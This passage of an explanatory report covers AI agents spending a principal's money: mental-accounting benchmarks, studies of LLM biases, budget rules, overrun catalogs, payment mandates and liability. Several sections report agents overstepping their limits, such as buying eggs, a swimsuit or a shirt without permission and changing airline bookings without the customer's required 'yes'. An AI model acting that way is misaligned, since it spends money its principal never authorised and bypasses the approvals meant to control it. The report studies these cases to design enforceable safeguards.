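These categories can overlap. An agent that pays a bill twice may have believed a dishonest seller or forgotten the first payment. A researcher could show it the first receipt just before the second request. If it then refuses to pay, poor record-keeping was probably part of the problem. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, duplicate payments and charges above the list price were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failed payment runs. Another 25 failed mainly because of a wrong final answer and 10 because of an incorrect expense report. A wrong answer can come from bad data as well as bad arithmetic.

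None of the benchmarks tested how agents treat interchangeable pots of money. *MarketBench* would need a new task to test this, because its models forecast costs and do not divide money among purchases. *Vending-Bench 2* would need to label parts of the opening $500, for example as "stock" and "fees", and record each order. Cash in the machine and goods in storage are poor substitutes for labeled pots, because the agent has to collect the cash or sell the goods before it can spend the money.

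*Agent Money Benchmark* already records every purchase, so it could detect mental accounting with a small change. Suppose an agent has $0.012 left and needs a filing that costs $0.010. In one version of the task, the whole balance is labeled "filings". In the other, $0.002 is labeled "filings" and $0.010 is labeled "prices", and the rules let the agent spend either amount on any purchase. If the agent buys the filing only in the first version, the labels have changed its decision. The benchmark currently would score this only as a failed task.

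*EcoAgent-Bench* may be the easiest to adapt to test for mental accounting because its tools have fixed prices and many of its tasks require one expensive purchase. A researcher could divide 370 units into 300 for "research" and 70 for "search", or 150 and 220, and let the software transfer units between them automatically. Deep research costs 260, so an agent that treats the labels as limits would buy it only with the first split. The test needs a model that usually buys deep research when it has 370 unlabeled units. GPT-5.4 did so on one task in 115, so the labels could prevent almost no purchases.

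## Why a model would keep mental accounts, and what reduces them

A language model could treat equal sums of money differently for several reasons, and each implies a different way to remove the effect.

| Possible cause | How it could produce a label effect | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The model continues a text as a person who keeps accounts would | Different training text |
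| Tuning on human preferences | Raters reward answers that match their own habits | Skipping or changing that stage of training |
| Recognition of a famous problem | The model reproduces a published result | New items and settings |
| Associated content | "Vacation fund" brings holiday spending to mind | A neutral name for the pot |
| Obedience to labels | The model reads the label as an instruction from the owner | A clear rule that any pot can pay for anything |

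These causes can also combine. For example, a model could learn from human text to spend bonuses on treats, and later training could strengthen the habit.

### Training text and human preferences

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and then finetune it on examples of instructions and good responses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of the two stages by swapping finetuning data between models with different patterns across 32 biases. Models finetuned on the same data should become alike if that data causes the biases, but should keep their own patterns if pretraining does. The study also repeats the finetuning with different random seeds to measure the role of chance. It concludes that biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. This is consistent with models learning biases by imitating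 human text, although the finding is about the 32 biases as a group and not mental accounting in particular.

Many developers add a training stage in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who keep mental accounts may favor responses that reflect mental accounting. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, offer this as a partial explanation for their results. They gave 16 questions from psychology to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, comparing a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Six questions tested preferences, such as attitudes to losses, and ten tested beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They ran each question 100 times and classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or neither.

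| Change in share of answers, in points | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger model instead of smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

The better models made fewer mistakes about probability but had more human-like preferences. On one preference question, a modified version of the jacket-and-calculator problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer in every run, and GPT-4 did so in 81% of runs. Claude 3 Opus gave neither the human-like nor the rational answer. "Human-like" here means similar to the participants in 1981, because most participants in Li and Feldman's replication refused to make the drive in either version.

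These results don't show that preference tuning is responsible. All 12 models had gone through it, and the newer ones also differed in design and in the amount of text they were trained on. The comparison by size is doubtful too, because Bini and colleagues count GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 although it scores higher on the general-knowledge test they list. With only six preference questions, one or two could create the trend. The trend may also have ended, since Marks and Vollberg found little loss aversion in the choices of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Testing the same model before and after tuning would give better evidence. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Itay Itzhak and others that found instruction tuning made certain biases stronger.

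### Copying what people choose

A model can also pick up human behavior from its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. The prompt added that people treat them differently, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery is always worth 10 units because the currencies have equal value.

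When the sure amount was also 10 units, 37.5% of the simulated buyers preferred it only if it was in the popular currency. When it was 5 units, 17.0% still did, giving up half the value to hold that currency.

In a second experiment, the models were told that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is also what anyone who treats the currencies alike would prefer. The models showed a bias of similar size, and GPT-4o inferred a preference for Tenits in every explanation it gave. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical. That seems a little harsh, because the models had already been told that people treat the currencies differently, and every example favored Tenits.

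Using two names for equal money is similar to keeping it in two labeled pots. But the prompt gave the models a reason to favor one name, so the experiments do not show that a model would separate "travel" dollars from "food" dollars without such a reason.

In a third experiment, the prompt described how people had responded to a series of coin-flip gambles. Models that read about loss-averse people accepted fewer gambles than models that read about people who sought gains. The models copied the reported choices, and it made no significant difference whether the prompt attributed them to 10,583 people or to 43.

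### Famous experiments, assigned characters and refusals

If a model behaves like the people in a published experiment, it may have the same bias, or it may have learned how participants are supposed to behave. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* separates these explanations with the same combinations of prompts it used for sunk costs. An effect suggests recognition if it appears only when the prompt names the experiment, and memory of the textbook story if it disappears when invented content replaces that story. The study also assigns the model characters to test whether its answers follow a role instead of the experiment, and it counts refusals separately.

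The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B without an assigned character. Framing is how much more often the model chose a sure option over a gamble when the prompt described gains instead of losses. Anchoring is how far an irrelevant number shifts the model's estimate toward it, from 0 (no shift) to 1 (the model repeats the number).

| Effect | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
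|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong majority | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing | 2.0 points | 61.9 points | 1.9 points | 78.7 points |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Refusing to divide points between two groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

The model showed conformity and framing effects only when the prompt named the experiment. The name may have worked as an instruction, and a test with the wrong name would help to check this. The lack of a framing effect without the name is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model almost always took the sure option in both versions, which left little room for a difference.

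Llama 3.3 70B showed clearer evidence of memory. When the prompt gave it an agreeable character and named the experiment, it agreed with the wrong majority in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones. Anchoring had a different cause. The model ignored the irrelevant number when it could already answer the question, but repeated that number when the quantity was invented. The number was then the only information available, so using it was arguably sensible.

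Characters could overwhelm an effect. In a test of whether people return favors, the agreeable character agreed to a burdensome request every time and the skeptical one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done it a favor. Describing an agent as "frugal" could similarly hide its response to labels. Characters also changed how often the model refused to answer. In the named textbook version of the group task, it refused 23.8% of the time without a character, but 2.5% with the agreeable one and 1.9% with the skeptical one. Comparing only the completed answers would therefore compare differently selected samples.

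The study did not include the ticket problem or any other test of money labels, though its design would suit one well. An effect would be a practical concern for agents if it appeared with new content and without the words "mental accounting" in the prompt. It would matter little if it required those words, because people who delegate their shopping seldom name a psychology experiment.

### Associations that change a choice

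*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether irrelevant images affect investment decisions. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. In each series of six choices, the stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying, or bad, with a 25% chance.

Before each choice, the model looked at an image and wrote down what memories it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the images had no connection to the investment. After the choice, the model learned how the stock had done, even if it had bought the bond, and estimated the probability *p* that the stock was good. A good stock earns $5 a round on average and a bad one loses $5, so the average payoff at a given *p* is:

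5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

This exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 0.8.

Zheng sorted the images into ten groups, from the most negative to the most positive. Each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng reports a total effect of 16.8 points, but the first and last groups are nine steps apart, which gives 15.1. The models' probability estimates rose by 0.03 points per step and averaged 49%, close to the correct average of 50%.

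The models also bought the stock much more often than their own estimates justified, even when Zheng removed the images. A taste for risk could explain the extra purchases, but not why a cheerful picture led the models to buy more. Curiosity about the stock does not explain the extra purchases, because the models saw its result whatever they chose.

The image seems to affect the choice through the memories the models write. Among models shown the same image, those with more positive memories bought the stock more often. Once Zheng controlled for the tone of the memories, the image itself had no significant effect. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4o-mini finetuned on invented good financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for a version finetuned on bad news. Finetuning on invented restaurant reviews, which have nothing to do with investing, also made a difference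 (51% with good reviews, 42% with bad ones).

A label such as "vacation fund" could affect an agent in the same way, by prompting it to write about holidays and treats. But Zheng's models had to write out their associations, which were still in the conversation when they chose. A two-word label in a list of balances may not prompt an agent to write any. The images also had a weaker effect on the GPT-5 models than on the older ones.

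### Knowing the rule without following it

These results suggest that an agent could explain fungibility correctly and still refuse to buy supplies with travel money. Zheng's models estimated the odds well and then chose against their own estimates. At an estimate of 50%, the stock is worth nothing on average, so buying it instead of the bond gives up $3 on average. Telling the models to use only their stated probability did not eliminate the mismatch between their estimates and their choices. Walsh and Barkett found something similar inside Gemma, where information about open and closed accounts had little apparent effect on wagers.

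An agent's answers to a quiz about fungibility are poor evidence of how it will spend money. It would be better to record what the agent buys and how much it thinks each purchase is worth. Suppose a researcher moves $10 from "supplies" to "travel" and the agent buys a train ticket it previously declined. If its estimate of the ticket's value has not changed, the label has affected the choice. If the estimate has risen, the label has affected how the agent values the ticket. Software that chooses purchases based on the estimates would stop the label from affecting the choice directly, but the label could still affect the estimates.

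### Labels as hints about what the buyer wants

The closest of these experiments to a test of money labels is in Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*. It tests a theory by Pedro Bordalo and others about how context affects choice. According to the theory, a buyer first decides what kind of purchase this is by comparing it with similar past ones. A jar of jam may count as a treat at a farm shop and as a staple at a convenience store. The category then determines how much weight the buyer puts on quality *q* and price *p*:

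value = α_Q q − α_P p

For a treat, α_Q should rise relative to α_P, so the buyer should care more about quality and less about price.

Sun and colleagues gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. They tested five kinds of cue, each with one version that suggested pleasure and another that suggested practicality. For one kind of cue, the buyer paid with a gift card or store credit instead of a checking account, and kept any unspent balance in both cases. They also varied price and quality to measure how strongly the models responded to each.

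Every model chose the premium product more often when given the pleasure cues. Paying with a gift card raised the rate by 36% over paying from a checking account, the smallest effect of the five. Describing the purchase as a treat after a small reward raised that rate by 248% over an ordinary purchase.

Spending a gift card more freely than money in the bank can be rational. The buyer can usually use the card only at certain shops, so a dollar left on it is worth less than a dollar in the bank. The gift-card result therefore may not show mental accounting, though it looks like it. Replacing the gift card with a second checking account marked "gifts" would remove the difference in value.

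The theory predicted the models' choices better than it predicted how they reached them. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both more weight on quality and less on price, about the 25% expected by chance. The evidence for categories was stronger. When eight earlier examples in the prompt all suggested pleasure, the models chose the premium product 74% of the time in a later neutral question, compared with 49% when all eight suggested practicality. The cues also had the most effect on products that were neither clearly treats nor clearly practical. Sun and colleagues conclude that models can match human choices without using the same mechanism.

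More capable models were not reliably less sensitive. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 responded about three times as strongly as the 4-billion one, while the larger Qwen 3 models responded less than the smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect in Qwen 3 and increased it in two of the four sizes. This seems to conflict with Zheng's finding that GPT-5 models were harder to distract. The results probably differ because Zheng told the models that the images were irrelevant, whereas a phrase like "a reasonable treat" is a hint about what the buyer wants. A better model might respond more to useful hints and less to useless ones.

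Swapping names and rules could show whether an agent is obeying the rules or acting on what it associates with the names. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of design to study how nine models rank assets by their reliability as money. Some prompts replace the real names with "Instrument 1" to "Instrument 8", and some swap the listed attributes of Bitcoin and US Treasury bills. For an agent with two pots, the rules could allow "travel" money to pay for anything and restrict "general" money to travel. An agent that followed the names instead of the rules would save the "travel" pot for trips and might spend the restricted "general" money on something else.

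### How the remedies compare

None of these studies tested a remedy on an agent with labeled pots, so all the results below come from related problems.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for rational decisions | Bini and colleagues' 16 questions | Rational answers rose 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs |
| Explaining the bias | Three of the same questions, on gains, losses and odds | Rational answers fell about 29 points |
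| Rewriting the problem | Named framing test in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* | The effect grew from 61.9 to 78.7 points |
| Showing the total | Bini and colleagues' instructions to consider total wealth | No significant improvement |
| Deciding on several choices together | Yechiam and Tarabeih's gambles | Reported human behavior mattered only when the gain and loss were equal |
| Calculating in code | A payoff rule applied to the probabilities from Zheng's models | Higher earnings than from the models' own choices |

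The first remedy was one sentence asking the model to act as a rational investor and follow expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Its effect was small considering that the large models gave human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions. Asking the model to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers to these questions by 3.9 points.

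The rational-investor sentence also made models 11.4 points more likely to describe their reasoning as analytical, and answers described that way were 40 points more likely to be rational. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 points, enough to account for the whole improvement. But the models described their reasoning after writing their choice, so the description may not reflect how they reached it.

Warning an agent about mental accounting could make it worse. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, yet human-like answers rose by about 20 points. Yechiam and Tarabeih found a similar effect when GPT-4o read a scientific abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains on average. The model's own ratio was 1.79 after reading the abstract, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Their prompt told the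 model to use only the information provided, so it may have been following instructions. In Bini and colleagues' study, however, human-like answers increased even though the prompt told the models to avoid those mistakes.

Debiasing instructions also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the judgment tests in *CogBias*, which come from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Accuracy here means giving the same answer in both versions of a test, so a sensible response to the failed investment in the mental-accounting test would lower it. Huang and colleagues also tried changing the models' internal activations. This cut biased responses by 26% to 32%, but random changes worked almost as well, and correcting judgment biases lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's performance on other benchmarks by 19 points.

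Rewriting a test problem can show that a model's answer came from memory. It is less useful for reducing mental accounting, because an agent's real tasks are already new to it.

No study has fairly tested whether showing a model its total wealth reduces mental accounting. Bini and colleagues told models to list every possible level of total wealth, calculate its utility and weight it by its probability. But their standard answer format put the choice before the explanation and limited the explanation to 50 words. If they kept that format, the models had to choose before doing the calculation. An agent with two $20 pots would have an easier task if software displayed "$40 available" above the two balances. Displaying all pending purchases together may also help, since GPT-4o's answers were less like people's when it answered all the gambles at once.

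Code can also choose what to buy. Suppose the two pots are labeled "travel" and "supplies", transfers are allowed, and the agent values a $30 train ticket at 50, a $15 adapter at 20 and a $10 notebook at 12. An agent that keeps to the pots can't afford the ticket and buys only the adapter. A short program that compares every combination costing up to $40 picks the ticket and the notebook, which are worth 62 together. It would make the same choice unless a label lowered the agent's estimate of the ticket's value below 20.

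That protection depends on the estimates, which can also be biased. When Zheng asked for a probability immediately after the image, the image shifted it slightly. The software should therefore have the agent estimate what each purchase is worth before showing it which pots hold the money.

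## Budgets for agents that spend a principal's money

Software can combine an agent's pots of money, or stop the agent from spending from one, only if it has the principal's rules for the money. People often state these rules loosely because a human assistant would ask about anything unclear. An agent may guess instead, so its budget needs rules for situations that a short instruction leaves out.

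### What a budget has to specify

The principal first has to define what each pot covers. If a hotel sells breakfast with the room, the breakfast could come out of either a travel pot or a meals pot. The principal also has to decide which pot pays for taxes, delivery charges and cancellation fees. The agent needs to know whether it may move money between pots, how much it may move, and who approves larger transfers. Money that belongs to different owners has to stay separate even when transfers between pots are allowed.

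A refund can go back to the budget the money was spent from, into a general balance, or to an account the agent can't spend from. Leftover money can return to the principal, carry over, or expire. Which of these happens affects what the agent should buy, as it does with prepaid credits.

The cost of the agent's own computation is easy to overlook, as in *Agent Money Benchmark*, where the budgets covered only data. The principal needs to decide whether the same budget should pay for tokens and what the agent should do when it reaches a limit.

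Reaching a limit doesn't always stop the spending. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a Fortune report about Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing company Maxio, whose agent used about $1,000 of tokens over a weekend. The agent's wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so the total had no limit. This isn't evidence of mental accounting, because an agent that considered only the total would also have kept working. Jenkins considers the agent's efficiency worth an occasional surprise, so he may not have wanted a hard cap. A principal who does want one needs to check that reaching the limit stops the agent.

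### One instruction in two versions

Suppose a principal writes:

> Book my trip to the Denver conference. You have $900 for travel and $200 for meals. Try to stay within it.

The agent pays $380 for flights and $450 for a hotel, which leaves $70 for travel and $200 for meals. The airline then refunds $60 for a seat upgrade it could not provide. The agent also finds a much more convenient return flight for another $190. Whether it can afford the change depends on rules that the instruction does not contain:

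| Transfers between pots | Where the refund goes | Available for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | To the principal | $70 |
| Not allowed | To the travel pot | $130 |
| Allowed | To the principal | $270 |
| Allowed | To the travel pot | $330 |

If the agent's computation has cost $15 and that also comes out of the travel budget, every figure falls by $15. "Try to stay within it" also leaves unclear how firm the limits are, so the agent could either buy the flight or refuse it and still be following the instruction.

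A precise version could read:

> Book my trip to the Denver conference from June 8 to 11. The travel pot is $900 and covers flights, the hotel, local transport, and their taxes and fees. The meals pot is $200 and covers all food and drink, including breakfast at the hotel. You may move up to $50 from meals to travel. Ask me before moving more, and do not move money from travel to meals. Put each refund back in the pot that paid. Return whatever is left to me on June 12. Your tokens and search fees come out of a separate $20. All three amounts are hard limits. If you reach one, or I don't answer a question within a day, stop and send me a report.

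The travel pot now holds $130, including the refund, and the agent can add $50 from meals. That makes $180, so it has to ask about the last $10. Few people would write these rules for every trip, but a company could write them once and change only the dates and amounts.

InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a news item that credits another website, describes a user who had returned a swimsuit and wanted help choosing a replacement. The agent skipped the usual confirmation step and placed an order using money from the refund.

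The report is not good evidence that the agent treated the refund as a windfall, though the purchase resembles the way people are thought to spend windfalls. The shop may have kept the refund as store credit and applied it automatically, in which case the agent never chose the source of the money. The agent's clearest error was buying something when the user wanted suggestions.

### What causes overruns

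Even a precise budget fails if the software doesn't enforce it. *Token Budgets*, by Sajjad Khan, collects public reports of agents that spent more than their users expected. Khan chose 21 GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a cost limit or had a report of runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' problem reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop".

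The search produced 110 usable reports from 2023 to 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed overruns in real use and 28 as admissions by a project's maintainers that a limit was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for a budget feature, and five are borderline.

The count of 63 is uncertain. Two people independently sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But Khan acknowledges that no single column of the published data reproduces the 63. The catalog also can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having them. A second search, of 20 popular projects chosen without budget keywords, found possible cases in 12, though only one person classified them.

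Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause, including those that are not confirmed incidents:

| Cause | Reports | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | The agent keeps repeating a step that fails |
| Poor cost reporting | 22 | Users cannot see what the agent is spending |
| Growing context | 13 | The agent sends more text with each call |
| Storage | 13 | Stored data drives up the cost |
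| No working budget | 12 | The software has no overall limit, or the limit stops working |
| Delegation | 11 | Several agents spend from the same balance |
| Dropped settings | 6 | The software ignores options meant for the model's provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | A file uses far more tokens than expected |

The two raters agreed only moderately on causes (kappa of 0.44), so these counts are rough. None of the causes requires mental accounting. A retry loop, for example, will use up a budget just as readily whether or not the money is labeled for a purpose.

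The largest reported loss was about $2,150, incurred by a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is expected from a search of complaints, since people seldom report prevented overruns.

### A budget that a program can use only once

Delegation can lead to overspending even when every agent checks the balance first. Suppose an agent has $5 and gives work to two subagents that share the balance. If both check it at the same moment, each finds enough for its own $4 task, and together they spend $8.

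Khan's remedy, written in the programming language Rust, is a budget that a program can use at most once. Spending $1 from a $5 budget uses up the $5 budget and produces a new one worth $4. Splitting a budget *B* uses it up and produces two smaller ones:

split(B) → B₁ and B₂, where B₁ + B₂ = B

The compiler rejects code that would copy the original $5 or spend it again after the split, so the programmer finds the mistake before the agent has spent anything. Programming-language researchers call a type whose values can be used at most once an affine type.

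The compiler cannot determine what a call to a model will cost, so the software enforces the spending limit with ordinary arithmetic. Before each call, it makes a high estimate of the cost and blocks the call if the estimate exceeds the balance. Otherwise, it sets aside the estimated amount. After the call, it subtracts the reported charge from that amount and returns the rest to the balance.

In Khan's test of the two-subagent problem, unprotected Python code exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. Three protected designs, including a Python counter with a lock that prevents simultaneous use, never exceeded it. Good code in another language can therefore protect a budget equally well, but the one-use type also stops careless code from running.

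The protection can block calls that the agent has enough money to make. The default method sets aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median is 2.5 times. At the average, an agent with $3 left could not make a 50-cent call, because the software would first try to set aside $3.10. A more exact method sets aside close to the true cost but delays each call by about one to two seconds. The limit can also fail for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output does not cover.

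None of the 21 projects in the catalog is written in Rust. Khan estimates that the type could have removed the underlying fault in at most 12 of the 110 reports, although any spending limit would have reduced the losses in the others.

*Concordat* follows the same principle in Python at runtime by deducting a subagent's allowance from its parent's balance. Any resource that is limited for the parent is also limited for the subagent.

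Because no compiler checks these budgets in advance, their safety depends on the library's code. The version that accepted negative allowances also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out, and the next version fixed both faults. Khan's type rules out negative allowances because it stores amounts as numbers that cannot fall below zero. *Concordat* does not include model prices, so the dollar limit does not work if a developer forgets to record dollar costs.

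### Approvals that do not depend on the prompt

A rule such as "ask me before moving more than $50" needs enforcement too. *Concordat* lets a developer define a step that the model can request but only a person can approve. It can also withhold a tool until the rules allow it.

Milad Sikaroudi, who wrote the library, tested the second method on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. When simulated customers first replied with "just do it and stop asking", a standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. The *Concordat* agent never made a change without one, because the software made the booking tools available only after a message containing "yes" or a close variant.

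That zero was certain in advance because the experiment used the same definition of "yes" to release the tools and to count violations. The useful evidence is how often the standard agent broke a rule stated clearly in its prompt. With cooperative customers it broke the rule in none of the 50 tasks, so a test without pressure would have missed the problem. The benchmark's scoring also missed much of it. In one set of runs, it gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unapproved change because the final booking was correct.

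### Hard pots or a pooled budget

Separate pots limit how much money a fault can destroy, but they can also leave money where it is worth little. In the earlier worked allocation, dividing $100 into fixed pots of $60 and $40 produced a value of 203.95, compared with 223.61 when the agent could allocate the money freely. Separate pots are worthwhile in that case if the protection is worth more than the difference of 19.66.

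Now suppose that, with probability *q*, a retry loop in the first use burns all the money it can reach before the agent has bought anything else. With fixed pots, the $40 for the second use survives and produces 126.49. With pooled money, nothing survives. The expected values are:

Fixed pots: 203.95(1 − q) + 126.49q

Pooled: 223.61(1 − q)

Fixed pots are better than pooling if the failure rate *q* is above about 13%. This threshold is high because these pots are far from the best division of the money. Pots of $25 and $75 produce 223.21 when nothing goes wrong, and they are better than pooling if *q* is above about 0.2%. A principal therefore gives up very little for the protection if they can predict roughly what each use needs, and much more if they can't.

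As a compromise, the principal can let the agent move up to $20 between the $60 and $40 pots. The agent can then spend $40 on the first use and $60 on the second, for a value of 218.2, which recovers almost three quarters of the value lost to fixed pots. However, a loop in the first use could then waste up to $80 instead of $60. Requiring approval for each transfer would keep that limit at $60 but take up the principal's time.

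All of this assumes that software enforces the pots. In Nabi and colleagues' program-repair experiments, agents sometimes far exceeded a budget that was stated but not enforced. A pot that exists only as a label in the prompt may therefore keep an agent from using money where it is needed without protecting any of it from overspending.

### What a payment mandate records

When an agent buys from outside sellers, companies that never saw the principal's instruction also need to know the principal's limits. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. AP2 records the user's approval in digitally signed records called mandates. The merchant receives a checkout mandate describing the purchase, and the companies that process the payment receive a payment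 mandate authorizing it.

A user who is present can sign both after seeing the final order. A user who wants the agent to buy later signs "open" mandates that state conditions instead. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. An open payment mandate can include a budget and a list of permitted payment methods. The purchase then takes place in four steps:

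1. The user approves the conditions on a screen that ordinary software controls, so that no language model can alter what the user sees.
2. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order. They contain a code calculated from its details, which would no longer match if anyone changed them.
4. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credentials check the order against the user's conditions, and the agent receives signed receipts.

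In a dispute, these records can show what the user approved and what each company saw, but the user's signature doesn't make a vague budget clearer. If the shoes cost $120, the records prove that the purchase broke the $100 condition and that the checks should have stopped it. They also prove that the agent stayed within its authority if the shoes are the wrong style but the conditions mentioned only the price.

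AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits an agent from using an open mandate for another order unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule serves the same purpose as Khan's one-use budget, but it applies to the shopping agent, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker. To enforce it, another company would have to keep track of used mandates. Someone also has to add up spending across separate mandates, because two valid $80 purchases can together exceed a $100 monthly budget.

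The current version of AP2 does not cover an agent that passes a mandate to another agent. It also does not specify how companies should store and retrieve the records or settle disputes, and it does not assign liability. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use when they write their own rules.

Mandates also help only if the purchase goes through them. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the writer asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. In under 10 minutes, it bought a dozen and arranged delivery for $31.43, although the writer had never asked it to buy anything. A shop that required a mandate would have rejected the order because the writer had not signed one, but a shop that accepts any order from a logged-in account with a saved card would have had no reason to reject it.

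Aashis Luitel describes a similar hypothetical case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks for a shirt under $30 and adds "do not buy it", but the agent still has access to a shopping account from weeks earlier and places an order. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that banks face the same gap, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

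In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would require some agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require records that connect the instruction to the retailer and the payment service.

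### Who bears the loss

Under US rules for debit cards and bank transfers, the buyer will usually bear the loss from an unwanted purchase. Under the Federal Reserve's 2010 *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, if a consumer gives someone else access to an account and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. The current interpretation uses the same wording, as quoted in SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*.

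Suppose a user gives an agent a debit card and a $100 limit, and the agent spends $300. If the rule applies to agents, the user bears all $300. If a thief had taken the card and spent the same amount, the user would owe at most $50 after reporting the loss within two business days of discovering it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Carelessness does not raise the $50 limit, even when the user has written the PIN on the card, an example given by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

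Lawyers and banks differ on how clearly the rule covers software. The commentary refers to a "person" and mentions a family member and a co-worker. Goodwin, a US law firm, considers it largely settled in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the user, rather than the bank, is responsible for a third party, "human or AI". The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, describes existing protections as having an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents by November 2026. Goodwin's reading seems safer for a user to plan around because it is less favorable to the user.

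Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. A payment counts as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which could include an agent that exceeded its instructions. But buyers can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a Goodwin analysis reprinted by Mondaq.

Goodwin sees the greatest risk in disputes between users and the companies that run their agents. A precise written budget is likely to be most useful in these disputes, because the user would want to show that the agent broke an instruction. A bank that treats the payment as authorized may have no reason to read the budget.

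CBS News reported that American Express has announced protections for purchases through specified AI agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) describes the company as the only credit card provider that protects buyers against an agent's mistaken purchases.

The UK has not settled the question either. In *Modernising payment services regulation* (July 2026), HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents. The consultation closed on October 6. The difficulty, according to the law firm Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), is that users no longer confirm individual payments but set objectives that the agent then interprets. The UK's competition authority has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases through agents, according to The Payments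 Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. The consumer group Which? cautions that nobody yet knows whether two card protections, Section 75 and chargeback, cover purchases within an AI platform.

Until the rules are clearer, a user can limit the loss in advance. Kiplinger passes on advice to open a separate checking account for the agent and keep only a small balance in it. The account is a hard pot that the bank enforces, if it has no overdraft and does not refill automatically, but like any other hard pot it can also strand money. If the $900 for the Denver trip had been in such an account, the agent could not have bought the $190 flight until its principal added $60.
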